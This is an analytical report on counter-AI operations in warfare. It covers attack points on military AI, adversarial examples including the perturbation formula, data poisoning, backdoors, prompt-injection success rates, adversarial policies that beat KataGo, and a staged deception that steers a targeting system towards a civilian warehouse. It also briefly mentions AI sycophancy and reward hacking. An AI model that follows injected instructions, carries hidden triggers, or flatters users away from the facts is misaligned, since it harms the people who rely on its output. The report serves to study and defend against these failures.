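# Counter-AI operations: how deliberately triggered failures change the risk of losing control of AI

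## What counter-AI operations are and what loss of control means

A counter-AI operation is a deliberate action to deceive, corrupt, degrade, hijack or disable an opponent's AI system. Examples range from a drone strike on a data centre to changing a few labels in a file of training images. States have long tried to fool each other's scouts and jam each other's radios, and computer security specialists have dealt with intruders for decades, but targeting AI is newer. AI safety researchers fear that people could lose control of very capable AI systems, though they mostly study failures that nobody causes on purpose. An induced failure, meaning an AI failure that an opponent brings about on purpose, is relevant to both counter-AI operations and loss of control.

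*AI and International Security*, a study by Puscas for the United Nations Institute for Disarmament Research, describes a hypothetical case in which an armed drone is looking for a convoy of military vehicles. The drone sends data to a decision-support system, software that analyses information and recommends actions to a human commander or official. A third party has gained access to the classification model and made small changes to the data that separate "enemy" from "non-enemy". The system therefore misidentifies civilian buses as military vehicles and sends the remote command post an alert with a high confidence score. The operation is moving fast and the operators trust the score, so they approve a strike on the buses.

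### One strike, four possible causes

An investigator who arrives afterwards finds burnt buses and a log showing a high score and a human approval, evidence consistent with several explanations.

It may have been an accident. Perhaps the developers trained the model on vehicles from one region and the army then used it in another, where buses look different. Puscas lists such shifts among the unintended failures of AI.

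It may have been misalignment, where an AI system pursues objectives its developers or operators did not intend. Puscas retells the textbook example of a cleaning robot that was rewarded for collecting dust and learned to throw it back into a corner and collect it again. A targeting model rewarded for finding vehicles could go wrong in a similar way. A milder version already worries the Chinese military. Liu reports in *China's military warned against 'dangers of AI sycophancy' on the battlefield* that the military's newspaper, PLA Daily, has warned of AI models whose answers depart from the facts to match their users' biases.

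The system's own user may have misused it. For example, an officer who wanted the buses hit may have loosened the settings until the software flagged them. Or an opponent may have caused the software to flag the buses, as in Puscas's account.

These causes partly overlap. An opponent will often exploit a weakness that could also have caused an accident, and an opponent who trains hidden aims into a model has deliberately produced misalignment. An induced failure differs from the others in that an outside party intended it, but the logs may not show that intent. Kunertova (2026), in *How NATO can integrate AI to prevail in future algorithmic warfare*, a study for the Atlantic Council, a Washington think tank, points out that complex AI-enabled systems are prone to accidents, which makes foreign interference hard to tell from malfunction.

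The word "counter-AI" also has several meanings. An essay in The Cipher Brief, by a former leader of digital transformation at the CIA, uses it mainly for protecting one's own AI from manipulation. An essay in The Forge, an Australian defence publication, uses it for undermining any advantage an enemy gains from AI, and proposes "data deserts" and "inverse logic" to exploit AI's dependence on data and predictability. A narrower meaning, an attack on the AI system itself, is the useful one for questions about control, because an army that only hides from a system leaves its owner in charge of it. This meaning also excludes attacks that use AI against targets that are not AI. A study of Chinese military AI projects in Breaking Defense (2021) found many that aimed to degrade American systems, for instance through adaptive radar jamming. Such jamming is a counter-AI operation only if the targeted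 system is itself AI.

### Where an opponent can get in

Security engineers start from a threat model, a statement of who might attack a system and with what access, knowledge and aims. Access varies widely between points of attack. The table lists these points in the order of a system's life, from its training data to the people who use it.

| Point of attack | What an opponent does there | Access the opponent needs |
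|---|---|---|
| Training data | Adds false examples or changes labels | The developer's dataset, or only the public material that the developer will later collect |
| Model weights (the numbers that training produces) | Steals them to study the model, or alters them | The computers of the developer or operator |
| Supply chain | Tampers with a ready-made model, a piece of code or an outsourced training run | A supplier, or a public site from which developers download models |
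| Sensors and inputs | Paints, camouflages, jams or spoofs what the system observes | The scene in front of the sensor; knowledge of the model helps |
| Tools (the browsers, databases and programs that an AI system calls on) | Plants instructions or false results in what the tool brings back | Any page, file or record that the tool reads |
| Communications and computing hardware | Jams links, cuts cables, hits relays, satellites or data centres | Radio range, network access or physical reach |
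| Human operators | Tricks, overloads or misleads the people who act on the output | A way to reach those people, such as an email |

Altering a model's weights requires breaking into the system, but an attacker may need only paint to alter what its camera sees. In Puscas's second version of the drone story, the attacker cannot get into the software and instead paints military insignia on civilian buses and other markings on the vehicles in the convoy the drone is looking for. The system flags the buses and misses the convoy. This time the operators realise that somebody has attacked the system, hold their fire, and turn off the target recognition. The attack does not cause a massacre, but it does deprive the operators of the tool.

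An attacker's knowledge of a system matters as well as their access to it. Security researchers call attackers "white box" if they have full access to the model, including its weights and training data, and "black box" if they have little or none. Puscas notes that constructing altered inputs normally requires white-box access, but that researchers have also done it without that access, in one study leading a network to read a stop sign as a yield sign. An attacker can also gain inside knowledge of a spy drone without capturing it, by breaking into the company that develops it.

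Kunertova considers humans, the last row of the table, more vulnerable than data, algorithms or computing power. People are exposed to phishing, social engineering and cognitive bias, and they risk losing skills as machines take over more tasks. In the first drone story, the corrupted model led to deaths only after a person approved the strike.

Computer security specialists sort attacks by whether they damage confidentiality, integrity or availability, and Puscas applies this scheme to AI. An attack on confidentiality extracts something secret. For example, an attacker can build a close copy of a model without seeing its weights by sending it enough inputs and recording the outputs. An attack on integrity makes the system give wrong answers while it keeps running. Researchers 3D-printed a turtle with a subtly altered surface, and an image classifier labeled it a rifle from various angles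 and in various lights. The turtle is an adversarial example, an input altered to make a model give a wrong output. An attack on availability slows or stops the system. "Sponge" inputs, for instance, make a neural network consume so much energy that its hardware underperforms, which could be disastrous in a vehicle that has to react in real time.

One kind of attack can prepare another. An attacker with a stolen copy of the model can privately test it to find the pattern of paint that works. For the question of control, integrity attacks are the most troubling because people continue to receive corrupted answers that they have no particular reason to doubt. A copied model still works for its owner, and it is obvious when a model has stopped.

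### Why nobody can simply patch a model

A neural network, the kind of program behind most modern AI, is a long chain of simple calculations whose result depends on many adjustable numbers called weights. At the start of training, the weights are more or less random. The network takes an example, such as an aerial photograph labeled "bus", and produces a guess. A formula called the loss function measures how far the guess is from the label. The training software then calculates which way to adjust each weight to reduce the loss, and replaces each weight w with w − η · ∂L/∂w, where L is the loss and η is a small step size. Over many steps, the guesses improve. In an image network, as The Forge's essay explains, early layers come to detect edges, and deeper layers combine these into shapes and whole objects. Developers then check the model on test data and deploy it.

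No one writes down what a bus is at any point in this process, so the usual remedy for faulty software fails here. In an ordinary program, an engineer who learns of a flaw can often find the faulty lines, rewrite them and send out the correction. A network has no such lines to rewrite, because what it has learned about buses is spread across weights that it also uses for trucks, tents and shadows. Developers have to repair it by training it further on new examples. This may introduce errors where the network used to be right, and a model that now resists one painted pattern may still fail on another.

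Defenders can train on adversarial examples, watch the system for anomalies, or restore an earlier copy of the weights if they know it is clean. But researchers at the US National Institute of Standards and Technology wrote in 2024 that "available defenses currently lack robust assurances that they fully mitigate the risks", a statement that The Cipher Brief essay quotes.

Kunertova argues that military AI creates no new kinds of vulnerability compared with existing cyber risks, and that the difference lies in the consequences once commanders depend on the systems. This seems right about how opponents get in, since stolen passwords, careless suppliers and jammed radios are all familiar. It fits the repair problem less well. Puscas also finds that defending AI systems is different from, and more complex than, defending other computer systems.

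### What counts as losing control

Loss of control means that the people responsible for an AI system can no longer reliably direct, correct or stop it. Many induced failures do not meet this definition. In Puscas's second story, for example, the operators switched the software off, which shows they were still in control.

The first story is harder to classify. The operators could have refused the strike or grounded the drone, but they had no reason to, because they did not know anything was wrong. If they discover the tampering the next day and withdraw the system, they have made a terrible mistake but have not lost control of the system. If the changed labels go on steering strikes for months, the operators' control begins to fall short of "reliably" in the definition, even though every switch still works. No sharp line separates these cases, and some frameworks grade the stages in between.

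An opponent also complicates the definition because control may pass to somebody else, whereas in the familiar picture AI escapes everyone's control. Rong and Hu (2025), two professors at China's National Defense University, had the familiar picture in mind when they asked in *Reflections on Warfare Brought by AGI* whether people could truly control artificial general intelligence, meaning AI that matches or exceeds human intelligence. *China's Military AI Roadblocks*, CSET's review of articles by Chinese defence writers, reports both fears. Some writers doubt that humans can totally control AI systems, while others worry that an attack on computer systems could let an adversary take control of them.

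The people responsible for an AI system may feel the same loss whether an attacker has hijacked it or nobody controls it, but the two situations call for different responses. A government can threaten a hijacker, bargain with them or ask them to stop, but it has no one to approach when nobody controls the system. There is also a middle case, in which an attacker tries to seize the system, or only to spoil its aim, and leaves it in a state that neither side can control. This is quite plausible because models are difficult to repair. If developers cannot change one behaviour of a model without disturbing others, an intruder who changes the labels presumably cannot either.

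### How reasonable it is to assume an attacker

The benign-environment assumption is that no outside party is trying to make the AI system fail. Critics say that alignment research, the effort to make AI systems pursue the goals people intend, relies on this assumption. The assumption is hard to defend for military AI in 2026.

Military AI systems are worth attacking, and the reward for corrupting them grows as more commanders rely on them. American forces use software called the Maven Smart System for several kinds of work, and it has informed their choice of targets in the war with Iran, according to *The Data Is the Target* (Bresnick and Probasco, 2026). Russia, China and Israel are adopting their own decision-support systems, and even Iran has reportedly used commercial AI models to find and target American bases. *The People's Liberation Army's Perspectives on Artificial Intelligence*,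 a RAND paper by Wang, Lathrop and colleagues (2026), treats integration as the key to "intelligentization", the Chinese military's term for building AI into its forces.

Some American writers want the United States to corrupt its adversaries' AI. Chuck de Caro, a former information-warfare researcher for the Pentagon's Office of Net Assessment, argued in C4ISRNet for a doctrine of "AI counter measures" against China, modelled on the Second World War tactic of dropping strips of aluminium foil to fill German radar screens with false echoes. He would pollute the data behind Chinese language models, look for flaws that result from how Chinese design teams are organised, exploit the biases of China's leaders, and burn out computer chips with microwaves. He also suggests naming a new fighter aircraft after a celebrity, so that Chinese analysts who search for it have to sort through irrelevant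 pictures. The Lieber Institute's *Data Poisoning as a Covert Weapon* (2025) makes a legal and strategic case for covert poisoning. CSET's *China's Military AI Wish List* (February 2026) is more restrained. It urges Washington to invest in deception and prepare to counter Chinese decision-support systems, while talking with Beijing about their responsible use. In Taiwan, 張志威, in *A Study of the Transformation in PLA Wargaming*, recommends that the navy use data pollution and tactical decoys against the mainland's military AI. These proposals are good evidence that people in and around these militaries are thinking about such operations, but they are no evidence that anyone has carried one out.

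Chinese military writing on counter-AI operations began with the general weakness of AI. PLA Daily (2020) observed that war is competitive, that it is normal to break into and damage a potential enemy's systems, and that algorithms built on big data are still vulnerable to poisoned data. The newspaper classed all of this as "reliability risk", along with ordinary accidents.

The fullest picture of the following years comes from Sam Bresnick of Georgetown University's Center for Security and Emerging Technology (CSET), who wrote the *Roadblocks* review. Bresnick explained in a podcast interview, *What China Thinks of Military AI with Sam Bresnick* (McBrien, Bresnick and Patja, 2024), that a keyword search turned up about 250 Chinese-language papers from 2020 to 2022, most of them in journals run by the military, its universities or the defence industry. Bresnick read about 130 in full. Some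 of the writers call AI's vulnerability to specialised attacks its Achilles' heel. Others warn that adversaries could contaminate training data, that a larger store of data is harder to protect, and that an army cannot know whether an enemy is already inside its networks. They mostly feared for China's own systems, and most thought the United States was ahead in military AI.

More recent Chinese texts treat the same weaknesses as targets in an enemy's systems. They had an older idea to build on. *Military Artificial Intelligence, the People's Liberation Army, and U.S.-China Strategic Competition* (Stokes, 2024) describes a Chinese concept that treats the networking of American forces as a source of exploitable dependencies. In May 2025 PLA Daily ran a series on data in warfare. *PLA Watch #5* (Morris, Gao and Wei, 2025) reports that the series called for "anti-AI warfare" strategies and frankly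 admitted that Chinese officers struggle with their own data systems. Another PLA Daily article that month listed data, algorithms and computing power as targets, according to *To China's War Planners, AI is Just Another Thing to Deceive* (Singer and Graham, 2025), published in Defense One. An army can attack data with junk inputs, corrupted examples and false vehicle signatures, and algorithms with inputs crafted to exploit a model's weak spots. It can bomb or hack computing power, or swamp it with electromagnetic noise. The article held that attacking all three at once is the most reliable way to "break intelligence".

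Training is better evidence of what the Chinese military is doing than a newspaper series, even one in a paper whose editors check articles against official positions. Defense One described an exercise at Zhurihe, in the Gobi Desert, in which one side filled the range with decoy guns and imitated the signatures of units. The other side's sensors and AI-assisted targeting selected these fakes as targets. Its artillery revealed its own positions by firing at them, and it lost more than half of its fire units. In August 2023, a Chinese air force drone regiment added real and fake targets to its drills. Chinese companies sell inflatable radar vehicles, camouflage that works across several kinds of sensor, and software for testing whether a model resists manipulation. Lyle Goldstein, quoted in Defense Priorities' *How China's military might use anti-AI tactics on the battlefields* (2025), judged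 that the Chinese military had been "moving swiftly in the direction of anti-AI tactics".

The list of real operations is shorter. The clearest example is Ukraine's campaign against the data centres of Yandex, the Russian technology company. One centre shut down after a drone attack, though Russian sources have played down the damage. This was an attack on availability, using explosives. O'Brien (2026), in *Targeting Data Centers As An Effective Tool Of War*, expects data centres to become standard targets in war and in conflicts short of it. Military computing systems have also been breached. Bernstein (2026), in *US Air Force cloud breach underscores risks ahead of 2027 zero trust*, reported in December on a breach of Cloud One, the US Air Force's cloud platform. Such access could be a first step towards tampering with a model, but a data breach does not establish that anyone did so.

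None of these cases shows a state corrupting the model inside a rival's working military system. It is hard to say how reassuring that is, because such an attack would be harder to notice than a burning data centre. A poisoned model would look, even to its owners, like one that makes mistakes.

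## How an intelligent attacker changes the probability of failure

Every AI model makes mistakes, and developers usually describe them with an average, such as the share of test images it gets wrong. An average is a fair summary when inputs arise by chance, but it can be badly misleading when an opponent chooses them.

### Average-case and worst-case risk

Let x be an input, for instance one aerial photograph, and let L(x) be the loss, meaning the harm that follows when the system handles x. Let D(x) be the probability that x turns up in ordinary use. The average-case risk is the expected loss over ordinary inputs:

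R_average = Σ D(x) · L(x)

Here Σ stands for adding up the terms over all possible inputs. Now let A be the set of inputs that an attacker can actually put in front of the system. The worst-case risk is the greatest loss among them:

R_worst = max L(x), taken over every x in A

The formula for worst-case risk does not contain D, so an input's rarity in ordinary use does not affect the result. Suppose a targeting system can encounter 10,000 equally likely scenes. It causes no harm in 9,999 of them and 1,000 units of harm in the other. Its average-case risk is 1,000/10,000, or 0.1 units. Its worst-case risk is 1,000 units if an attacker can stage the harmful scene, and zero otherwise. A defender can therefore reduce worst-case risk by improving the model or by shrinking A, for instance by limiting who can feed data to the system.

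To turn worst-case risk into a probability of failure, you also need to know how often somebody attacks. If a fraction q of inputs comes from an attacker who succeeds with probability s, and ordinary inputs cause a failure with probability p, the overall probability of failure per input is (1 − q)p + qs. If p is 1 in 10,000 and the attacker always succeeds, an attacker behind 1 input in 10,000 roughly doubles the failure rate, and one behind 1 input in 100 raises it about a hundredfold. Nobody has published good estimates of q or s for military systems, so the formula is more useful for showing how the failure rate depends on p, q and s than for calculating it.

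### Trying again

*AI and the Future of Cyber Competition* (Hoffman, 2021), a CSET brief, gives an example from Sven Krasser, chief scientist of the security company CrowdStrike, in which a detection system stops 99% of attempts. Each attempt succeeds with probability p = 0.01, so n attempts all fail with probability (1 − p)^n, and at least one succeeds with probability 1 − (1 − p)^n. For 500 attempts this is 1 − 0.99^500, or about 99.3%, and it reaches 50% at 69 attempts.

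This calculation assumes that every try has the same chance of success, that the tries are independent, and that nobody stops the attacker in the meantime. Real tries are usually not independent. VentureBeat reported results for prompt injection against Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.6. In prompt injection, an attacker hides instructions in material that an AI system reads, and the system follows them as if they came from its user. When the model operated a computer through its graphical interface without added safeguards, one attempt succeeded 17.8% of the time, and the success rate reached 78.6% by the 200th attempt. Independent tries at 17.8% would have passed 78.6% by the eighth. The likely reason is that some targets are easier to attack than others, so an attacker who has failed 50 times is probably facing a difficult one. In a constrained coding environment, none of 200 attempts succeeded.

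Attackers also learn, which has the opposite effect. *How Vulnerable Are AI Agents to Indirect Prompt Injections?* (Dziemian, Lin and colleagues, 2026) describes a public competition in which 464 people made about 272,000 attempts against 13 models and succeeded 8,648 times. Success rates ranged from 0.5% to 8.5% across models. Successes rose roughly linearly with attempts, so the participants were not running out of ideas. For several models, successes began to rise faster at some point, probably because somebody had found a strategy worth reusing.

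### Many copies and several checks

Suppose 1 input in 10,000 causes a dangerous failure, and an army runs 1,000 copies of the same model. If each copy receives one independent, ordinary input, there will be 0.1 failures on average. The chance of at least one failure is about 9.5%, and the chance that all 1,000 copies fail together is negligible. But because the copies are identical, an attacker who knows a triggering input and can deliver it to all of them causes 1,000 failures at once.

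If all 1,000 copies happened to watch the same random scene, they would still average 0.1 failures per round, but the failures would occur together in rare rounds. An attacker makes failures occur together and also raises the average. The calculation for an attack assumes that the trigger works every time and reaches every copy, which is less plausible for 1,000 drones looking at different hillsides than for 1,000 office assistants reading the same web page.

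Hoffman reports that researchers at the security firm Skylight Cyber found a flaw in Cylance's machine-learning antivirus product, which strongly associated certain strings of characters with harmless files. When they attached such strings to 384 malicious files, the product classified 84% of them as harmless. Cylance disputed that the trick was universal and said it had fixed the flaw.

Using a mix of different models protects against crude attacks, but much less against an attacker good enough to beat the strongest model in the mix. Dziemian and colleagues took 44 attacks that had beaten Claude Opus 4.5, the most robust model in their competition, and tried them on the other models, where they succeeded between 44% and 81% of the time. Attacks that had beaten the weaker Qwen3 VL never worked on Opus 4.5.

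The same problem affects layers of defence. If two checks each miss 1% of bad inputs, and their misses are independent, both will miss 1 in 10,000. If they miss exactly the same inputs, both will miss 1 in 100. Both figures assume that bad inputs arrive at random, but an attacker searches for inputs that beat both checks and needs only one. An attacker with a private copy of the first check can test 10,000 candidates against it and keep the 100 or so that pass. Even if the misses are independent, about one of those should also beat the second check, and the second check's owner will have seen only 100 attempts instead of 10,000. Developers sometimes combine several algorithms so that one might catch what another misses, but Hoffman cites an argument that these ensembles may not become truly robust either, because they leave the underlying weakness in place.

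### What a clean test record is worth

If a system passes n independent tests without a failure, testers can say with 95% confidence that its failure rate is below about 3/n. This is called the rule of three. A system that fails at rate p passes all n tests with probability (1 − p)^n. Setting this to 5% and solving for p gives roughly 3/n, because the natural logarithm of 0.05 is about −3. For example, if 10,000 tests produce no failures, the 95% upper bound on the failure rate is about 3 in 10,000.

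The rule holds if the tests are independent random draws from the same mix of inputs that the system will receive in use. An attacker does not draw from that mix. If a system has a billion equally likely inputs, a failure rate of 3 in 10,000 allows for 300,000 dangerous ones, and the rule gives no bound on the probability of failure when someone searches for them.

Testing with attacks does not remove the difficulty, because a fixed set of attacks is only a sample. *The safety number that was zero until someone tried* (Heaton, 2026) describes a test of Auto Mode, a setting in Anthropic's coding tool that replaces permission requests with an automatic safety check. An outside firm ran 72 prompt-injection scenarios ten times each and recorded no successes. If the 720 runs were independent, the upper bound on the success rate would be about 0.4%. But ten runs of one scenario are nearly the same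 test, so a bound of 3/72, or about 4%, is more defensible. The security researcher Johann Rehberger then designed a targeted attack that worked roughly 60% to 80% of the time on a small sample. Both results can be correct, because the bound covered attacks like the 72 and Rehberger's attack was different.

Nasr and colleagues tailored attacks to each of 12 recent defences for language models and got past them more than 90% of the time, according to *Risk Under Pressure* (Ehghaghi, Ecsedi and colleagues, 2026). The defences' developers had originally reported failure rates near zero.

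### The attacks on superhuman Go programs

The clearest demonstration comes from the board game Go, in which two players place stones to surround territory and capture each other's stones. By 2022 the best programs played far better than any human, and because they had learned by playing against opponents, they should have been hard to trick. *Adversarial Policies Beat Superhuman Go AIs* (Wang, Gleave and colleagues, 2022) tested this on KataGo, the strongest publicly available program. Several of the researchers worked at FAR AI, a non-profit that studies AI safety.

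The researchers trained a second program, the adversary, to beat KataGo. They could run KataGo's network on any position but could not see its weights. The adversary played repeatedly against a frozen copy of KataGo, learned only from its own moves, and faced a stronger version whenever it began to win. When KataGo played without search (looking ahead), the first adversary won 99.9% of games by getting KataGo to pass too early, which ended the game. The researchers blocked this with a simple rule and repeated the training.

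The next adversary used a different trick, luring KataGo into building a large ring of stones and then capturing the ring. It won 97.3% of 1,000 games when KataGo searched 4,096 positions per move, a setting at which KataGo plays well beyond human strength. It still won 72% of 50 games when KataGo searched 10 million positions per move, which takes over an hour per move on good consumer hardware. Training this adversary took about 14% of the computing power used to train KataGo.

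The same adversary lost to human amateurs, because it had learned only where KataGo was weak, not how to play Go well. One of the researchers, a Go expert, learned its strategy by studying its games and beat a top-ranked KataGo bot more than 90% of the time without computer assistance. A flaw that takes a lot of computing power to find may therefore take none to exploit. People had been playing KataGo since 2019 and, as far as the researchers knew, nobody had exploited the weakness before, so years of ordinary games had made KataGo look more reliable than it was.

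KataGo's developers responded by adding ring positions to its training. The original adversary then lost all 50 games against one later version. After further training it won 47% of its games against the improved program at 4,096 positions per move. Tseng, McLean and colleagues (2024), in *Can Go AIs Be Adversarially Robust?*, went on to test three defences more thoroughly:

- Training on hand-made examples of the attack cut the old adversary's win rate to zero. A retrained one got back up to 92%, with 8% of the computing power spent on the defence. Another adversary found an unrelated trick and won 91% of its games.
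- Nine rounds of alternating attack and defence produced a program that beat every earlier attack. Two new versions of the ring attack beat it 90% and 81% of the time.
- Replacing KataGo's type of network with a vision transformer, a quite different design, did not remove the weakness either. The new program lost 78% of its games to a retrained adversary.

That last result matters for the calculation about two checks, because two networks built on different principles shared a blind spot. The defences did make attacks harder, and the adversary that had won 81% of games won only 4% when the defended program searched more deeply. Tseng and colleagues concluded that it is easy to defend against any fixed attack, but they found no defence that withstood an attacker who adapts.

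### Choosing the moment

If an army has ten critical days in a year, an accidental failure, which happens on a random day, has a 10/365 chance of hitting one of them, or about 3%. An attacker who can choose when the failure happens can raise that chance close to 100%, and can trigger the failure in many copies of the system at the same hour. This assumes that the attacker recognises the critical day and can still reach the system when it comes. One way to keep a failure in reserve is a backdoor, which is hidden behaviour that a particular trigger sets off. Hoffman expects states to start preparing attacks on well-defended systems long before they need them.

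The victim may get little warning. In the Go games, KataGo typically estimated its chance of winning at above 99% for most of the game, and often predicted defeat only one move before it lost the ring. An operator watching this estimate would have seen the problem too late to prevent the loss.

However, an attacker who saves a failure for the best moment may find that it no longer works, because models change. Wang and colleagues found that an adversary trained against an early version of KataGo did not work well against later versions. Suppose the defender updates a model every month, and each update independently has a 10% chance of closing the flaw by luck. The probability that the flaw survives a year is then 0.9^12, or about 28%.

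### Whether larger models and longer reasoning help

After the first Go results, FAR AI's essay *AI Safety in a World of Vulnerable Machine Learning Systems* (2023) gave a 20% chance that researchers would solve the problem before AI transforms the world, 45% that they would solve it afterwards, and 35% that they never would. These were subjective guesses. The more optimistic hope was that models would lose their weaknesses simply by becoming more capable.

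More capable models have been somewhat more robust. *AgentPerturb* (October 2026) measured how far the scores of AI agents fell under controlled disturbances, which are a gentler test than an opponent who adapts. The three most capable models lost less than half as much as the others on average. Yet two DeepSeek models that differed by a single point in general capability differed more than tenfold in how much they lost on one benchmark. The link between capability and robustness looks even weaker under real attack. In the competition that Dziemian and colleagues ran, attacks tended to succeed less often against more capable models, but the correlation of −0.31 could easily be due to chance with only 13 models (p = 0.3). A model's family and training seemed to matter more than its general ability.

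Newer models are not reliably safer either. *A Red-Team Study of Anthropic Fable 5 & Opus 4.8 Models* (2026) found that the newest of three Anthropic models was the least robust on a matched set of attacks. Anthropic reported that its Mythos 5 had the best result yet on an outside prompt-injection benchmark but scored between two earlier models on coding and computer-use safety tests. For models that deal with the physical world, *RedPhys* (2026) found that larger models were more accurate on clean inputs but still vulnerable, and that models with extra training in physical reasoning were among the easiest to attack.

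Part of the confusion may come from asking whether an attack works and ignoring how much computing power it takes. Ehghaghi and colleagues measured the computing power needed to get language models to comply with half of a set of harmful requests. A compute-heavy attack that requires access to the weights needed 20 times more computing power on a model with 7 billion weights than on one with 0.5 billion. A lighter attack that wraps the request in ready-made templates needed only 2.8 times more, and within ten tries it still worked on 94% of requests. These models are small by current standards, but the gap suggests that testing only the most elaborate attack can overstate a model's robustness.

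The evidence on reasoning is just as mixed. Reasoning models write out intermediate steps before they answer, and their operators can let them write more. *Trading Inference-Time Compute for Adversarial Robustness* (Zaremba, Nitishinskaya and colleagues, 2025) found that extra reasoning made two OpenAI models harder to attack. In many cases, with important exceptions, the success rate of attacks fell towards zero. *Does More Inference-Time Compute Really Help Robustness?* (Wu, Xiang and colleagues, 2025) found the same benefit in smaller open models, but extra reasoning made them easier to attack when attackers could access the reasoning steps. According to *Get RICH or Die Scaling* (2025), extra reasoning helps most where training has already made a model robust.

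Results from 2026 differ on whether reasoning makes models harder to hijack. The competition's selected attacks succeeded against Kimi K2 35% of the time without reasoning and 30% with it. But *Automating Agent Hijacking via Structural Template Injection* (2026) found that switching reasoning on made Qwen-Flash easier to hijack in nearly every scenario. With one simple attack in a banking scenario, the success rate rose from 33% to 66%. According to the paper, reasoning made the model better at carrying out complicated instructions, including the attacker's, but no better at spotting the attacker's instructions. *RAPO* (2026) found that models devote a smaller share of their reasoning to safety as attacks grow more complex. In *Thought-Transfer* (2026), one behaviour planted through poisoned training data persisted about 80% of the time however long the model reasoned. *I Think, Therefore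 I Attack* (Illendula, Livingston and colleagues, 2026) showed that attackers can also target the reasoning itself.

Like deeper search in Go, longer reasoning often helps, sometimes a lot, but an opponent can sometimes exploit it. A buyer cannot infer from a model's general ability how well it will withstand attack.

### What holds attackers back

A determined attacker can still fail. Worst-case risk depends on A, the set of inputs an attacker can reach, and researchers tend to define A broadly. Participants in the prompt-injection competition saw the whole preceding conversation and knew exactly which action they had to cause. Dziemian and colleagues therefore treat their success rates as an upper bound on the models' vulnerability to such attacks. An attacker without access to the target model has to develop attacks on a substitute, and these may not work on the target. When Ehghaghi and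 colleagues built attacks on one model and used them on another, the attacks succeeded on about 15% of requests.

Attackers in war get little feedback and few repeat tries. An army that paints its vehicles to fool an enemy drone may never learn whether the paint worked. Hoffman contrasts computer networks, which attackers may be able to probe repeatedly, with autonomous weapons in physical combat, where encounters are episodic. Krasser's attacker has a 1% chance of success with one try and about 5% with five, but almost certainly succeeds with 500.

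Detection changes the attacker's chance of success the most. Suppose each try succeeds with probability p, exposes the attacker with probability d, and otherwise changes nothing, and that exposure ends the campaign. The chance of succeeding before being exposed is p/(p + d), even with unlimited tries. If p is 1% and d is 5%, the attacker succeeds one time in six, whereas without detection a persistent attacker would almost always succeed. Monitoring can therefore be worth more than a somewhat better filter, but only if the attacker has to practise on the real system. An attacker with a stolen copy can practise in private, so d stays close to zero until the attack itself.

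Some opponents who could attack a model will not try. They may fear retaliation if the victim traces the attack to them, or have easier options. Ehghaghi and colleagues argue that real attackers have finite budgets and weigh the cost of an attack against what it gains them, so a defender can aim to make attacks too expensive instead of impossible. Hoffman expects attackers to avoid machine-learning defences where they can, for instance by stealing a password. Ukraine's drones, for example, reached Yandex's data centres without exploiting a flaw in any model.

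## Deceiving sensors, data feeds and decision-support systems

An opponent who cannot reach a model's weights or training data can still change its inputs. The model then works as its developers intended but gives a wrong answer because the opponent has altered the scene, the signal or the stored data.

### Ways to change what a model sees

Adversarial examples exploit quirks of a model. To make one, an attacker leaves the model's weights alone and adjusts an image to increase the loss L, the measure of error that training reduces. One simple method replaces each pixel value x with x + ε · sign(∂L/∂x), where ε is a small number and the sign shows which direction raises the loss. No pixel changes by more than ε, so a person may notice nothing, but thousands of these tiny changes can together change the model's answer. Outside the laboratory, attackers can rarely edit the pixels in an enemy's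 camera, so they have to print or paint a pattern that may not work once the camera has photographed it.

Decoys and camouflage don't require this calculation, and they fool both people and models. An analyst who looks at the original photograph will often catch an adversarial example, since a bus with a strange sticker still looks like a bus, but may well miss a good decoy. Suppose an army has 20 rocket launchers and puts out 80 convincing copies. If neither the enemy's model nor its analysts can tell them apart, only one strike in five hits a real launcher, even if the model did well in testing.

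Spoofed navigation signals target the satellite navigation receiver, which usually contains no AI. The receiver calculates its position from the travel times of radio signals. Radio waves travel about 300 metres in a microsecond, so a transmitter that imitates the signals and shifts their timing by a few microseconds can move the calculated position by about a kilometre. A drone that correctly identifies a launcher but reports false coordinates will mislead every system that uses its report.

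The last method is to corrupt the large data sets that analysts' tools search. Bresnick and Probasco argue that the rise of AI analysis makes data corruption a possible military strategy, which could profoundly affect civilian uses of data. For example, ships broadcast their own identities and positions, and anyone who adds false ships to the record to confuse a navy also confuses ports, insurers and other crews. Unlike poisoned training data, false records that a finished model looks up do not alter its weights, so deleting them solves the problem if somebody finds them.

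### From a false signal to an approved strike

*AI Decision Support Systems*, a policy memo by Rosen and Anderson-Samways for the Institute for AI Policy and Strategy (IAPS), sketches how an army might use such software. The software combines intercepted messages, satellite images and social media posts into a ranked list of targets, then proposes ways to strike them. A deception could pass through each of these steps.

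Suppose an opponent wants an army to bomb a food warehouse and take the blame. The opponent parks wooden rocket launchers beside the warehouse, broadcasts scripted military radio traffic nearby, and has a few social media accounts mention convoys at night.

The satellite's camera accurately records shapes that look like launchers. A thermal camera might reveal that their engines are never warm, which would expose the trick. If the army has only one photograph, the error moves on to the classifier, which labels the shapes "launcher" with a score of 0.94. Many classifiers calculate this score with a formula called softmax:

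p_i = exp(z_i) / Σ exp(z_j)

Here z_i is the model's raw score for category i, and the sum runs over all the categories the developers chose. The results always add up to 1, so if "wooden copy" is not a category, the whole total is split among the others, and most of it will go to "launcher". The 0.94 therefore means the object looks more like a launcher than like anything else on the list. Developers can reduce this error by adding a category for decoys or by training the model to flag unfamiliar objects.

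Next, the software combines the photograph with the radio traffic and the posts. Suppose 1 in 1,000 such sites holds launchers, and each source multiplies the odds by 10. If the sources are independent, the odds rise a thousandfold, which takes the probability from 0.1% to about 50%. If one opponent staged all three, together they should count as roughly one source, and the probability is about 1%. Software that ignores this possibility makes the error much worse at this step, because it counts each additional fake as new evidence.

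The warehouse now appears near the top of the list, next to an estimate of civilian harm. That estimate relies on the same false picture, so it may count warehouse workers as soldiers. In the IAPS memo's example, new intelligence indicates that the target is about to move. The analyst asks for options that use only forces already in place, and the available munition has a larger blast radius. An opponent could create this pressure by faking signs of departure, and the officers would then weigh civilian lives against the escape of a target that does not exist.

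A person still has to approve the strike. Pfaff (2026) points out in *Fighting with Data*, a US Army War College Press monograph, that operators can review sensor data to check whether a classifier has found a tank, but cannot know in advance whether an AI-generated plan will work. If the launchers are wooden, even reviewing the sensor data may not help. The officers would do better to ask why anyone would park launchers there and how they came to be noticed. Barrett-Taylor and Wilde (2025) argue in *A Digitized, Efficient Model of War* that digital targeting discourages such questions because it strips a target of its context.

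### Misalignment and automation bias

If the army bombs the warehouse, its investigators will face the same puzzle as in Puscas's story of the burnt buses. Rosen and Anderson-Samways classify spoofed sensor data, poisoned training data and hidden triggers as "adversarial compromise". They also describe two other problems that could put the warehouse at the top of the list.

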